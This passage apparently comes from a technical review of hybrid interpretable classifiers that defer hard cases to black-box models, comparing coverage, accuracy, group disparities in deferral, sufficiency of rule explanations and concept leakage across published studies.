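In November 2026, Schwartz and colleagues reported much lower coverage on the same collection of bird photographs. Their hybrid is the bird tree described earlier, which uses at most eight questions before it predicts or defers. The tree covered 57% of the photographs when the whole hybrid was as accurate as a soft concept bottleneck model. The 33-point gap between this coverage and that of "route, interpret, repeat" does not show that the latter method explains that much more of the data.

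The two results use different standards for accuracy. At 57% coverage, the hybrid matches the accuracy of another concept model, whose label predictor is a two-layer network with about 60,000 parameters. At 90% coverage, the other hybrid is four points less accurate than an unrestricted black box. Each hybrid can trade accuracy for coverage. Schwartz and colleagues produce a family of trees by varying the penalty for deferral, so a user who accepts more errors can choose a tree that covers more than 57%.

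The inputs also differ, since the tree receives hard concepts while the experts in "route, interpret, repeat" receive scores. Hard concepts carry less information than scores, so it is harder for a readable model to reach the same accuracy with them.

The methods differ most in what counts as explained. When the tree covers a photograph, its path gives a sufficient explanation: every photograph with the same answers along that path gets the same species. The path also explains the decision not to defer. In "route, interpret, repeat", a photograph counts as covered once an opaque selector sends it to an expert, whether the rule for that photograph has two conditions or more than a hundred.

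The tree's size also makes its task harder. A tree with eight levels has at most 256 leaves, so if each of the 200 species had one, only 56 would remain for deferring or for species that vary in appearance. By contrast, each of the six experts has a separate set of weights for every species.

The black boxes also differ. Schwartz and colleagues used an Inception network on images 299 pixels wide, while Ghosh and colleagues used a convolutional network on 448-pixel images. For birds, a person can follow both the routing and the decision through eight questions or fewer on 57% of the photographs, at the accuracy of a soft bottleneck. Small networks over concept scores can classify 90% to 95% of the photographs, with accuracy two to four points below the black box's.

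### Results on tables of records

Studies of tabular hybrids usually compare the whole hybrid with the black box on the same test set, so their figures need no correction. The table lists some of these figures. Its converted trees come from CART-and-convert.

| Data set | Method | Coverage | Hybrid accuracy | Black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, employment | HybridCORELS | 70% | 74.0% | about the same |
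| Criminal records, reoffending | HybridCORELS | 43% | 68.1% | lower |
| Breast masses, malignant or benign | Converted tree | 88% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | Converted tree | 84% | 95.1% | 96.5% |
| Spam e-mails | Converted tree | 54% | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Spam e-mails | Converted tree | 80% | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| Spam e-mails | Multistage tree | at least 75% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| California house prices | Multistage tree | at least 75% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
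| Census, income | Multistage tree | at least 75% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Wine | Multistage tree | at least 75% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

Ferry and colleagues found that HybridCORELS could cover about 70% of two census datasets without losing accuracy. One is the income data from their earlier experiments, and the other contains records of 203,358 people in Texas, where the task is to predict who is employed. The result held with all three types of black box they tried.

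Very short rule lists are enough for this. One of Ferry and colleagues' employment models covers 73% of people with four rules. It predicts that women in the highest age group are not employed, that husbands and wives without a disability are, that native-born people in the highest age group are not, and that the household's main respondent is employed if they have no disability. The black box handles everyone else, and the model's accuracy is 73.7%. Ferry and colleagues chose their example models by accuracy on the test data, so these individual figures are slightly inflated, but the finding that 70% of the data can be explained without losing accuracy comes from averages over five splits of the data.

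On the criminal records, adding rules made the system more accurate than the black box alone. The model has three rules:

- A person aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend.
- A person aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes will reoffend.
- A person aged 30 or over with one to three prior crimes will not reoffend.

A random forest decides the remaining 57% of cases. Ferry and colleagues see this as an example of the "sweet spot" that their theory predicts, since simple rules can't overfit the way a forest can. The evidence from this one model is weak because its test set has only about 1,230 people, which gives its accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared consistently on this dataset when HybridCORELS learned the rules before the black box, though it appeared less clearly when the black box was trained first.

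Training the black box to specialise in the deferred cases raises accuracy on those cases by more than it raises the accuracy of the whole system. The largest improvement on deferred cases that Ferry and colleagues measured with one type of black box was 2.27 points, on the employment data at 95% coverage. Only 5% of people reach the black box at that setting, so the whole system gains about a tenth of a point.

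Heile and colleagues give the broadest results for tabular data. They compared their multistage trees with XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of trees, on 17 datasets. The multistage trees could defer at most 25% of the test cases, so readable trees decided at least three-quarters of them. Averaged across the datasets, their figures put the multistage trees 0.4 points below XGBoost in accuracy and a single tree that never defers 1.8 points below.

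The hybrid's largest loss by far was on a benchmark dataset called "Rl", where it scored 3.1 points below XGBoost. Heile and colleagues also measured how many cases each hybrid had to defer to come within two points of XGBoost on every one of 25 datasets. Their method had to defer about 40%, which leaves 60% coverage, while every earlier hybrid they tested had to defer most cases.

The converted trees did worse on average. Across the 15 datasets in Schwartz and colleagues' main comparison, the black boxes averaged 86.9% accuracy. The hybrids averaged 85.1% when the tree had to cover at least half of the training data and 83.9% when it had to cover at least three-quarters. Two datasets, spam and a small set of sonar echoes, account for about two-thirds of the three-point drop in accuracy at the higher coverage.

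High coverage with no loss of accuracy is informative only if the readable model is more accurate than always giving the most common answer. On thyroid disease records, the converted tree covered every case with 93.9% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for the black box. But only 6.1% of the patients have the disease, so a model that always answers "no" would also be 93.9% accurate. Schwartz and colleagues warn that deferral has little to offer on such data.

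### What determines the coverage?

The quality of the concepts or features matters a great deal. On the spam data, the multistage trees were 12 points more accurate than the converted tree at roughly the same coverage. Even the single tree that Heile and colleagues trained without any deferral was 92.5% accurate, so the converted tree's lower accuracy was not due to its method of deferring.

Schwartz and colleagues' exact search needs yes-or-no features, so they reduced each numeric column to a single question, whether the value was above the column's median. In a separate experiment, they kept the original numbers and tuned the trees by cross-validation, and the average accuracy over all coverage levels rose from 87.5% to about 94.3%. They changed the features and the tuning together, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

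The bird results support the same conclusion. An ordinary concept bottleneck was 23 points less accurate than the black box with the convolutional network (0.65 against 0.88), but only six points less accurate with the transformer (0.86 against 0.92). The attributes and photographs were the same, so the transformer's embedding probably gave better concept values. The hybrid built on the transformer had 95% coverage and lost two points of accuracy, compared with 90% and four points for the hybrid built on the convolutional network.

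Coverage also depends on how long the rules are allowed to be. In the main comparison by Schwartz and colleagues, each extra leaf had to improve the objective by the equivalent of 1% of the training data. For the spam data, that is about 37 errors per leaf, which rules out many useful but narrow distinctions. Longer rules allow more coverage at the same accuracy, but they give a person more to read. Heile and colleagues measured the amount of reading as the average number of questions a case passes through in the readable trees. With half of the cases deferred, most datasets needed an average of at most 5.5 questions to get within two points of XGBoost, and none needed more than 7.5.

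The kind of readable model seems to matter less. Schwartz and colleagues compared their trees with the rule lists of Frost and colleagues at matching levels of coverage. On the four largest datasets, each with 10,000 to 41,000 records, accuracy never differed by more than 0.4 points.

High coverage sacrifices less accuracy when the labels are noisy, because the black box can't predict the noise either. On a dataset of home-equity loans, a single tree was 70.5% accurate and XGBoost 71.2%. On a survey of older people's visits to doctors, the tree was slightly more accurate, at 80.3% against 80.0%. Deferring to the black box on such data gains almost nothing. Heile and colleagues therefore recommend hybrids mainly for problems where a single well-optimised tree falls short.

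A short underlying rule has the same effect even when the data has no noise. In an artificial puzzle with an exact logical answer, the tree that Schwartz and colleagues found by exhaustive search covered every case and made no errors, while a random forest got 89.5% right. A standard tree-growing algorithm was only 92.1% accurate at full coverage, because no single feature helps predict the answer on its own. Coverage can therefore be low even when a good rule exists, because the search failed to find it.

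Much of the variation in coverage comes from the target the developer sets. "Route, interpret, repeat" normally stops at 90% coverage, so its seven results between 90% and 98% are weak evidence of how many bird photographs or X-rays are simple. HybridCORELS likewise stays close to the minimum the user sets, since covering more cases would mean more errors or more rules.

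## Which examples are deferred, and why are they hard?

Hybrids tend to defer cases on which the black box also makes more mistakes than usual. A case may be hard because the concept list lacks a relevant concept, the label is wrong, or the training data contains few similar cases, and each problem needs a different remedy. Hybrids can also defer some groups of people more often than others, so that some groups rarely or never receive a readable reason.

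### Do residuals collect the hard cases?

In "route, interpret, repeat", each residual is less accurate than the one before it on the images that reach it. Because the networks change as well as the images, Ghosh and colleagues also ran the original black box on the images left over after each round. It did badly on them too, so much of the decline must come from the images being harder.

Training doesn't guarantee this result, because the experts mostly learn to copy the black box. An expert can therefore handle a photograph that the black box gets wrong and make the same mistake.

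On the bird photographs, the original transformer black box correctly identified 83% of the final residual, compared with 92% of all photographs. Ghosh and colleagues call the original black box's performance on the leftover images "abysmal", which is too strong for the birds. Most of the transformer's mistakes are on photographs that the experts decide, which come with a rule. Out of 1,000 photographs, it gets about 80 wrong, and only eight or nine of those are among the 50 that go to the residual.

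On tabular data, Heile and colleagues measured test error separately for the cases that a single tree decides and those it defers to XGBoost.

| Data set | Tree's error, covered cases | Black box's error, deferred cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol (a benchmark) | 0.07% | 6.56% | 94 |
| Phishing websites | 0.68% | 11.84% | 17 |
| Bike rentals | 1.57% | 14.88% | 9.5 |
| Customers leaving a company | 3.04% | 14.16% | 4.7 |
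| Wine | 4.67% | 19.49% | 4.2 |
| Jasmine (a benchmark) | 13.97% | 32.39% | 2.3 |
| Rl (a benchmark) | 16.57% | 24.34% | 1.5 |
| Home-equity loans | 25.59% | 36.43% | 1.4 |
| Criminal records, reoffending | 31.59% | 36.24% | 1.1 |

The error is more than ten times as high in the deferred region on only two of the nine datasets. The ratios are largest where the tree makes almost no errors on the cases it keeps. The ratio for Pol is unstable because the tree's error of 0.07% is smaller than its variation between runs. The differences in percentage points vary less, from about 5 to 18.

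Deferred cases remain harder to predict even when the black box is specialised for them. In the multistage version, the final black box is trained with extra weight on the deferred cases, but on ten datasets Heile and colleagues could not distinguish its accuracy on those cases from that of the original XGBoost. On the census income data, both models classified 70% to 71% of the deferred people correctly, while the whole hybrid was 87% accurate overall.

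A tree can also keep hard cases. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, is male. No model was right much more than 63% of the time. The multistage hybrid could have deferred up to a quarter of the cases but deferred none. XGBoost was no more accurate than the trees, so deferring to it would have gained nothing.

### What makes a case hard?

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier that may decline to answer with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the classifier would be right on a share a of all inputs, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is 1 as long as c is at most a, and a / c beyond that. In the invented example with 1,000 photographs, the expert is right on 840, so an ideal selector could reach 80% coverage with correct predictions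 only. The expert's actual accuracy at that coverage is 92.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of error terms:

gap ≤ label noise + limited capacity + ranking error + sampling error + other problems

Limited capacity means that the classifier cannot express the right rule. Ranking error means that the selector accepts the wrong inputs. The other problems include changes in the data after training. The printed formula for the capacity term contains a mistake, because it gives zero whenever a two-class classifier answers "yes", even if "no" is far more likely. The bound does hold if the term measures how much less often the classifier is right than the best possible classifier.

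An expert that works from predicted concepts can also fail when a concept is missing or mispredicted. In both cases, inputs with identical concept values end up with different labels, which affects the expert in the same way as label noise.

A developer can separate most of these causes by testing several models on the deferred cases. Suppose a hybrid defers 100 photographs, and four models that never trained on them give these results:

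| Model | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Readable expert, predicted concepts | 60 |
| Flexible network, predicted concepts | 63 |
| Flexible network, true concepts | 82 |
| Image network | 90 |

The first two models have the same inputs, so the gain of three photographs comes from a richer kind of function. Longer rules, another expert or a different type of formula could recover at most about three photographs. This small gain suggests that the rule language is not the main problem.

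Correcting the concept values adds 19 photographs, so mispredicted concepts are the biggest problem here. Fixing this requires a better concept predictor, which may need more images with concept labels. Ghosh and colleagues found that correcting concepts on images handled by the last two bird experts raised accuracy. However, the "true" bird attributes are majority values for the whole species, so correcting them also reveals information about the correct species.

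The image network gets another eight right, which suggests that the photographs contain something the concept list lacks. Someone can look at those eight and try to name the missing concept. But if the frozen embedding doesn't capture that concept, the concept will fail Ghosh and colleagues' 70% filter, and the embedding will have to change.

No model gets the last ten right. Some may be mislabelled, which a second annotator can check. For noisy labels, Rabanser and Papernot recommend repeated labelling and training losses that tolerate them. Neither will help if the photograph itself is ambiguous, and the residual then has no advantage over an expert. Other photographs may show rare cases, such as a species in unusual plumage. A developer can count similar training images, or train on growing subsets of the data and check whether the error is still falling. If it is, collecting more images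 of that kind should help.

These differences are only a guide, because an image network can miss something the concepts capture, and the order of the tests can affect how much each cause seems to contribute.

Overfitting is a separate problem, since a black box that has memorised training labels makes deferral look more useful than it is. A developer can detect this by comparing the black box's accuracy on deferred training cases and deferred test cases. A possible fix is to decide what to defer using out-of-fold predictions, where the prediction for each training case comes from a black box that didn't train on it.

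Heile and colleagues tried out-of-fold predictions on six datasets. Accuracy fell on five and stayed the same on the sixth, though most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Memorisation was therefore probably not the main reason for deferral in those models. Their training weights were already designed to limit overfitting, so memorisation could still matter in simpler hybrids.

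### Why the selector cannot identify the cause

A selector that takes only predicted concepts as input must give the same output for any two images with the same concept values. Suppose 100 photographs share one set of values, and the expert assigns all of them to one species, which is right for 60. The other 40 may belong to a species that differs in a feature missing from the concept list, their wing colour may have been misread, or they may be mislabelled. The expert's outputs and the selector's inputs are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires new information, such as corrected concepts, a second label or the image itself.

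Soft concepts help the selector a little. A score of 0.55 for "grey back" indicates doubt, so the selector can learn to defer such images. But if the concept predictor gives a wrong concept a score of 0.98, the selector cannot distinguish it from a correct one. Weak rules are easier to handle. If an expert fails whenever exactly one of two concepts is present, the selector can detect this from the concepts and learn to reject those inputs.

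Adjusting the selector's cut-off changes how many images it accepts, but not the order in which it accepts them. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot argue that calibration, which rescales confidence scores to match actual accuracy, does little to close the gap because it seldom changes the ranking of the inputs.

In the trees of Schwartz and colleagues, every deferred photograph has a path of concept answers, so a developer can collect all the photographs that reach a particular leaf and inspect them together. A leaf defers only where the black box did better in training, so pure label noise cannot explain the deferral unless the black box has overfitted.

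### Who is deferred?

The best evidence on groups comes from classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests such classifiers on five datasets of images and text. It defines each group by the true label and a feature that often, but not always, accompanies that label. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to predict fluid from the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated.

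Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the classifiers answered fewer cases, but accuracy in the least accurate group rose less or even fell. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. In a task on celebrities' hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier answered fewer cases.

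Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A confidence threshold of 1 removes all margins between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Group's average margin | Accuracy, all cases answered | Accuracy with the threshold | Coverage with the threshold |
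|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The threshold removes uncertain answers, both right and wrong. It removes a larger share of the wrong answers in groups where most answers are right, which raises accuracy, and a larger share of the right answers in groups where most are wrong, which lowers it. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions with a mild condition on their shape, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily decreases it if it starts below. When they trained on the loss of the worst-off group, the groups' accuracies were more equal before any answers were removed, and every group then improved as coverage fell. However, this training requires a group label for each example.

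In a hybrid, members of a group with less accurate predictions would still get an answer from the black-box residual, but they would go without an explanation more often than others. When an interpretable expert handles their case instead, it could make a confident mistake and give a readable reason for it.

More recent work also suggests that coverage will be uneven. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention can amplify disparities because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that abstaining on low confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. It proposes instead making predictions for a small subgroup consistent with the broader groups it belongs to, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction.

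*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) measured coverage directly in three networks that match images with text. The coverage gap is the overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against land or water backgrounds, the gap was 13 to 22 percentage points at a target coverage of 80%. The confidence score was the difference between the two highest class scores. With two classes, this difference depends heavily on the background. If a forest background lowers a waterbird's "waterbird" score by one point and raises its "landbird" score by one, the difference falls by two points, while the highest score falls by only one.

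Using the highest score alone reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error among answered images by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change evened out coverage less and raised the error in the worst setting by more than five points. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to the confidence score can even out coverage, but increases errors. Adding noise worked better than switching to the highest score for one of the three networks on the second dataset.

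No published study seems to have measured how coverage, or access to explanations, differs between groups in a concept-based hybrid. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, who trained a black box to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images with water or land backgrounds. It was right on 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of waterbirds on land. An expert trained to imitate it classified a waterbird as a landbird and gave "forest" as part of the reason. The explanation exposed the mistake, but the results include only accuracy for each background, not how many birds of each kind the experts classified.

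Readable selectors make unequal access easier to find. In Ferry and colleagues' three-rule model for predicting reoffending, every rule requires a person to be at least 24, so everyone younger goes to the black box. The rules in their employment model cover only people who are in the highest age group or have no disability, so younger people with a disability go to the black box.

These two models are only examples, and other rule lists could divide people differently, but both show that a hybrid can leave an entire group without explanations. The predictions for deferred people may also be less reliable. In Heile and colleagues' results on reoffending, the black box was wrong for 36% of the people the tree deferred, while the tree was wrong for 32% of the others.

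## Does an expert's rule really explain the prediction?

An expert's rule explains only part of how a hybrid reaches its prediction. The hybrid estimates the concepts from the image, chooses which model will decide, and then turns the concepts into a label. In "route, interpret, repeat", people can read only the last step, since the first two depend on opaque networks.

### Which steps can a person read?

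Designs differ mainly in how they choose the model.

| Design | Image to concepts | Choice of model | Concepts to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Route, interpret, repeat" | Opaque network | Opaque network over concept scores | A rule for each image |
| Bird tree that can defer | Opaque network | Path through the tree | Path through the tree |
| Rule list on a table of records | Not needed | Rules | Rules |
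| Several formulas, no residual | Opaque network | Opaque network over the image | Formula |

The step from image to concepts is opaque in every design for images, so a reader has to trust that each concept means what its name suggests. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) shows how a concept's name can be wrong without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten 0 or 1 is even. If its concept called "one" detects zeros, the rule "one → even" gives the right answer every time. Correct final answers don't rule out such a complete swap, but training on labelled concepts makes it unlikely.

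Even if every concept is right, the choice of model still needs explaining. Barbiero and colleagues point out that when a system picks from a fixed set of rules, a person can check all the rules in advance, but which rule applies still depends on the input. "Route, interpret, repeat" has the same limitation.

### When is a rule sufficient?

A sufficient explanation fixes the prediction, so that every input that satisfies it gets the same output. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) illustrates the idea with a classifier of landscapes. If "contains a zebra" is the reason for calling one picture a savannah, then every picture with a zebra should get that label, even when the system gives a different reason for it. Sufficiency is a matter of degree, and *DISCRET* (2024), a method for estimating the effects of treatments, states it next to a weaker measure called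 consistency:

sufficiency(x) = share of the inputs satisfying x's explanation that get the same prediction as x

consistency(x) = share of the inputs given the same explanation as x that get the same prediction as x

A hidden selector can make a rule perfectly consistent but not sufficient. Suppose expert 1 labels a photograph with the rule "grey legs AND striped back → bay-breasted warbler", and 100 test photographs satisfy both conditions. The selectors divide them as follows:

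| Model that decides | Photographs | Labelled bay-breasted warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Expert 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Residual | 10 | 3 |

If only the 70 photographs at expert 1 come with this exact rule, its consistency is 1. Its sufficiency is 0.85, because the hybrid gives another label to 15 of the 100 birds with grey legs and a striped back. A user who sees only the rule cannot tell which birds these are.

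In the table, expert 1 has a perfect record on the birds it receives. The method doesn't guarantee this either, because Ghosh and colleagues check each rule only on the photograph it comes from. Another bird with grey legs and a striped back can have a different wing, belly or bill, and any of these differences might change the expert's answer.

For the covered photographs, the full list of concept scores is a sufficient explanation of the label. The selectors and experts take only these scores as input, so two photographs with identical scores always get the same label. But a person can't use a list of around a hundred scores. Rounding the scores to yes or no makes the list easier to read but removes the guarantee, because scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for grey legs both count as "yes" in a rule, while the selector can treat them differently.

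*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. Take the most detailed explanation that the chosen vocabulary allows. If it applies to a share c of all inputs, and a share d of those get a different prediction, then no shorter version of it can have a sufficiency above

1 − c × d

A shorter explanation applies to all the same inputs and to others as well, so it keeps the same exceptions, though they may be a smaller share of the total. With c = 2% and d = 10%, the upper limit on sufficiency is 0.998, which rules out very little. The proof also gives a tighter limit when the share of inputs an explanation applies to is known. If an explanation applies to 4% of inputs, the same exceptions make up at least 5% of those inputs, so its sufficiency is at most 0.95.

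Requiring perfect sufficiency also makes explanations longer. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) finds that methods with strict logical guarantees tend to produce more complex explanations, and that relaxing the guarantee slightly can simplify them. For a hybrid, a short rule published with its measured sufficiency, such as 0.95, may be more useful than a perfectly sufficient rule with 80 conditions.

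### What rule lists and trees add to the explanation

Rule lists and trees have no hidden selector, so in the bird tree of Schwartz and colleagues, the path through the tree fully explains how the concepts lead to the prediction.

In a rule list, however, the rule that matches is seldom the full reason. The employment model of Ferry and colleagues has four rules, and the last one predicts that a household's main respondent is employed if they have no disability. Consider a woman in the highest age group who is the main respondent and has no disability. She satisfies this rule, yet the model predicts that she is not employed, because the first rule covers women in the highest age group. The third rule likewise removes everyone in that age group who was born in the country. A sufficient version of the fourth rule has to include the negation of both:

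main respondent AND no disability AND NOT (woman in the highest age group) AND NOT (native-born in the highest age group) → employed

The full reason can omit the second rule, since that rule also predicts "employed". In general, though, a rule's full reason gets longer the later the rule appears in the list, and the full reason for a deferral includes the negation of every rule. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) note in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* that any decision list or tree can be rewritten as an unordered set of rules. This removes the dependence on order by putting the extra conditions into the rules themselves. Trees limit the growth because no path is longer than the tree's depth.

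Zhong and colleagues also show an advantage of exact rules over explanations that only approximate a model. They trained readable rule sets on three credit datasets and collected explanations for the cases the model classified as positive, such as refused loans. They then used the explanations alone to classify new cases. They never flagged a case the model had classified as negative when they used explanations built from the model's own rules. When they used explanations from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, they wrongly flagged 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% of the negative cases in the three datasets.

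### Do the named concepts matter to the prediction?

Ghosh and colleagues tested their explanations in two ways, both of which concern the concepts that an expert weights most heavily. The completeness score measures how much of the black box's accuracy these concepts can reproduce:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the black box − chance)

To measure how accurately the concepts predict the label, Ghosh and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons to convert the concept scores back into an image embedding, which the black box's original last layers then classified. For the transformer on the bird images, the experts' ten most important concepts had a completeness of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the ten most important concepts from a single expert trained on all the images. Chance accuracy with 200 species is 0.5%, so if the black box is 92%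 accurate, these scores correspond to accuracies of about 83% and 69%.

The higher score is good evidence that the experts select informative concepts. It doesn't show that their rules are right, because the test replaces those rules with an opaque network. The network can combine the ten concept scores in ways no expert does, and it can use any extra information the scores carry. The choice of concepts may also help it. The experts weight concepts separately for each species, so if the ten concepts vary with the predicted species, the selection alone is a clue to the answer. This would also help with a single expert, but several experts can produce more distinct selections.

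In the other test, Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. On the same birds, it fell by 53% for their experts. Among two rival systems with a single expert, it fell by 28% for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 42% for the one using concepts extracted from the finished black box.

A drop of 53% shows that the experts depend heavily on these concepts. Comparing the three drops is harder, because a model can depend on its concepts just as much but spread that dependence over more of them. Suppose one model uses only "black wing", while another uses "black wing" and "black back", which nearly always occur together. Zeroing "black wing" ruins the first model's predictions and barely affects the second's, though "black wing" is part of a true explanation for both. A larger drop therefore indicates that a model relies on fewer concepts,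 which makes its explanations easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.

Zeroing concept values also misses conditions that require a concept to be absent. If an expert calls a lesion benign because it has no blue-whitish veil, the value for the veil is already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little. Zeroing can also send a photograph to a different expert, because the selectors use the same concept values. Unless the test keeps the routing fixed, some of the lost accuracy may come from the change of expert.

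Neither test measures whether a rule is sufficient for the label. A direct test would find all the test images that satisfy each rule and count how many get the same label from the complete hybrid, which requires no new training. Ghosh and colleagues caution that the concepts their experts find may not cause the label, and that assessing causes would require estimating how the concepts interact.

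### Leakage: when a concept score carries more than the concept

A rule can also fail as an explanation because its concept scores contain hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the score for grade. It might output 0.97 for a high-grade tumour that has probably spread and 0.80 for one that probably hasn't. A doctor reads both scores as "high grade", but the label predictor uses the difference to choose the treatment.

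Checking concept accuracy doesn't reveal this, because both scores are correct once rounded. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got 100% of the concepts and labels right. They then gave each label predictor the true concept values. One kept its accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a label predictor trained on the true values, because it had relied on information that those values don't contain.

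Two measures published in 2025 use information theory to detect leakage without this kind of substitution. Parisini and colleagues compare how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

concepts-task leakage = max(0, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

Here c is the true concept, ĉ the predicted score and y the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. If two treatments are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. If the true grade provides 0.2 bits of information about the treatment and the predicted score provides 0.5, the leakage is 0.3. The leakage score averages this value over all the concepts, and a companion score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts contain about one another.

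The other measure comes from Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, and covers all the concepts together:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the amount by which the predicted concept scores reduce uncertainty about the label when the true concepts are already known. To estimate it, a developer trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the predicted scores, then subtracts the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. If the losses are 0.60 and 0.45, the leakage is 0.15.

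The two measures can disagree. Suppose the predicted grade loses 0.1 bits about the treatment through ordinary mistakes and gains 0.1 bits about spread. The measure of Parisini and colleagues is then zero, because the totals match, while that of Makonnen and colleagues is positive. On the bird data, the measure of Makonnen and colleagues must be zero, however much hidden information the attribute scores carry. The "true" attributes there are majority values for each species, and Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor given those values identified every bird correctly, so no uncertainty about the species remains.

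The evidence for the first measure is also stronger. Its correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the predicted ones was 0.72 across models trained on the birds and 0.49 across those trained on skin lesions. An older measure had correlations of 0.44 and −0.06. Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure mainly on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. Their estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage fell, but a few were negative, although the true quantity cannot be.

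### Can leakage inflate coverage?

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the concept list was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when the label predictor was too simple for the task (in seven of nine). Leakage was also higher when yes-or-no concepts were represented by scores that can take many values. Hybrids of the "route, interpret, repeat" kind are exposed to all three problems. They pass on soft scores, use deliberately small experts, and exist partly because concept lists have gaps.

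The concept predictor is trained separately from the experts, so training the experts can't cause it to encode extra information about the label. But it works from the embedding of a black box that has already learned to separate the classes, and its scores can still carry that information. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained in two such stages leak about as much label information as those trained jointly.

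Leakage matters for coverage because a selector accepts the images on which its expert does well, whatever the reason. Suppose 100 photographs all show grey legs and a striped back. Sixty are of species A and forty of species B, and the difference between them is not on the concept list. The embedding distinguishes the species, however, and the score for grey legs happens to be above 0.9 for A and below 0.8 for B. An expert can use that difference to label all 100 correctly, so the selector accepts them and they count as explained. The extracted rules could then be:

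grey legs AND striped back → species A

grey legs AND striped back → species B

With yes-or-no concepts, the expert could label at most 60 of the photographs correctly. The selector would probably reject the whole group, so coverage would fall by 100 photographs. Soft scores give higher coverage because of a difference that appears in neither rule.

How much this happens in practice is unknown. Ghosh and colleagues compared their experts with earlier models that use hard concepts. The experts scored higher than the better of two such models: 0.86 against 0.81 on the birds, 0.87 against 0.84 on the animals, and 0.87 against 0.73 on the X-rays. Leakage could account for some of the difference, but the experts were scored only on the images they cover, and the models differ in other ways. Leakage may also be part of the reason "route, interpret, repeat" covers 90% or more, while the bird tree,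 which uses hard concepts, covers 57%.

A developer could test for leakage by rounding the concept scores to yes or no, retraining the selectors and experts, and comparing coverage at the same accuracy. Searching the extracted rules for identical conditions with different labels would be quicker. The surest remedy is to use hard concepts, which take only yes-or-no values. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models whose concept predictor was trained separately and passed on only such values, although Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage even with hard concepts.

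### More experts, more to read

Several experts can give reasons that fit an individual case better than one expert can. The completeness scores support this, since ten concepts from the specialised experts preserved more of the black box's accuracy than ten from a single expert. The explanation for one photograph also needn't mention features that matter only for other birds of the species.

Using several experts makes the whole model harder to understand. A single bird expert has a weight for each of 108 concepts in each of 200 species, or 21,600 in total. Six experts have 129,600. A species can have up to six descriptions, and a reader who knows one can't tell when another will apply. "What if" questions also become harder to answer. If the bird's legs had been brown, the first expert might have given a different label, but the selector might also have sent the photograph to another expert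 with a different rule.

Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable to a person if that person, given the same inputs, would arrive at the same outputs. Checking this fully for a rule over yes-or-no concepts means going through every combination of values. Six concepts have 64 combinations, while 80 have more than 10²⁴. Several experts with six concepts each are therefore far easier to check than one expert with 80, if the experts do use fewer concepts and the reader knows which expert applies. On the bird data, the experts distilled from the convolutional network sometimes met neither condition.

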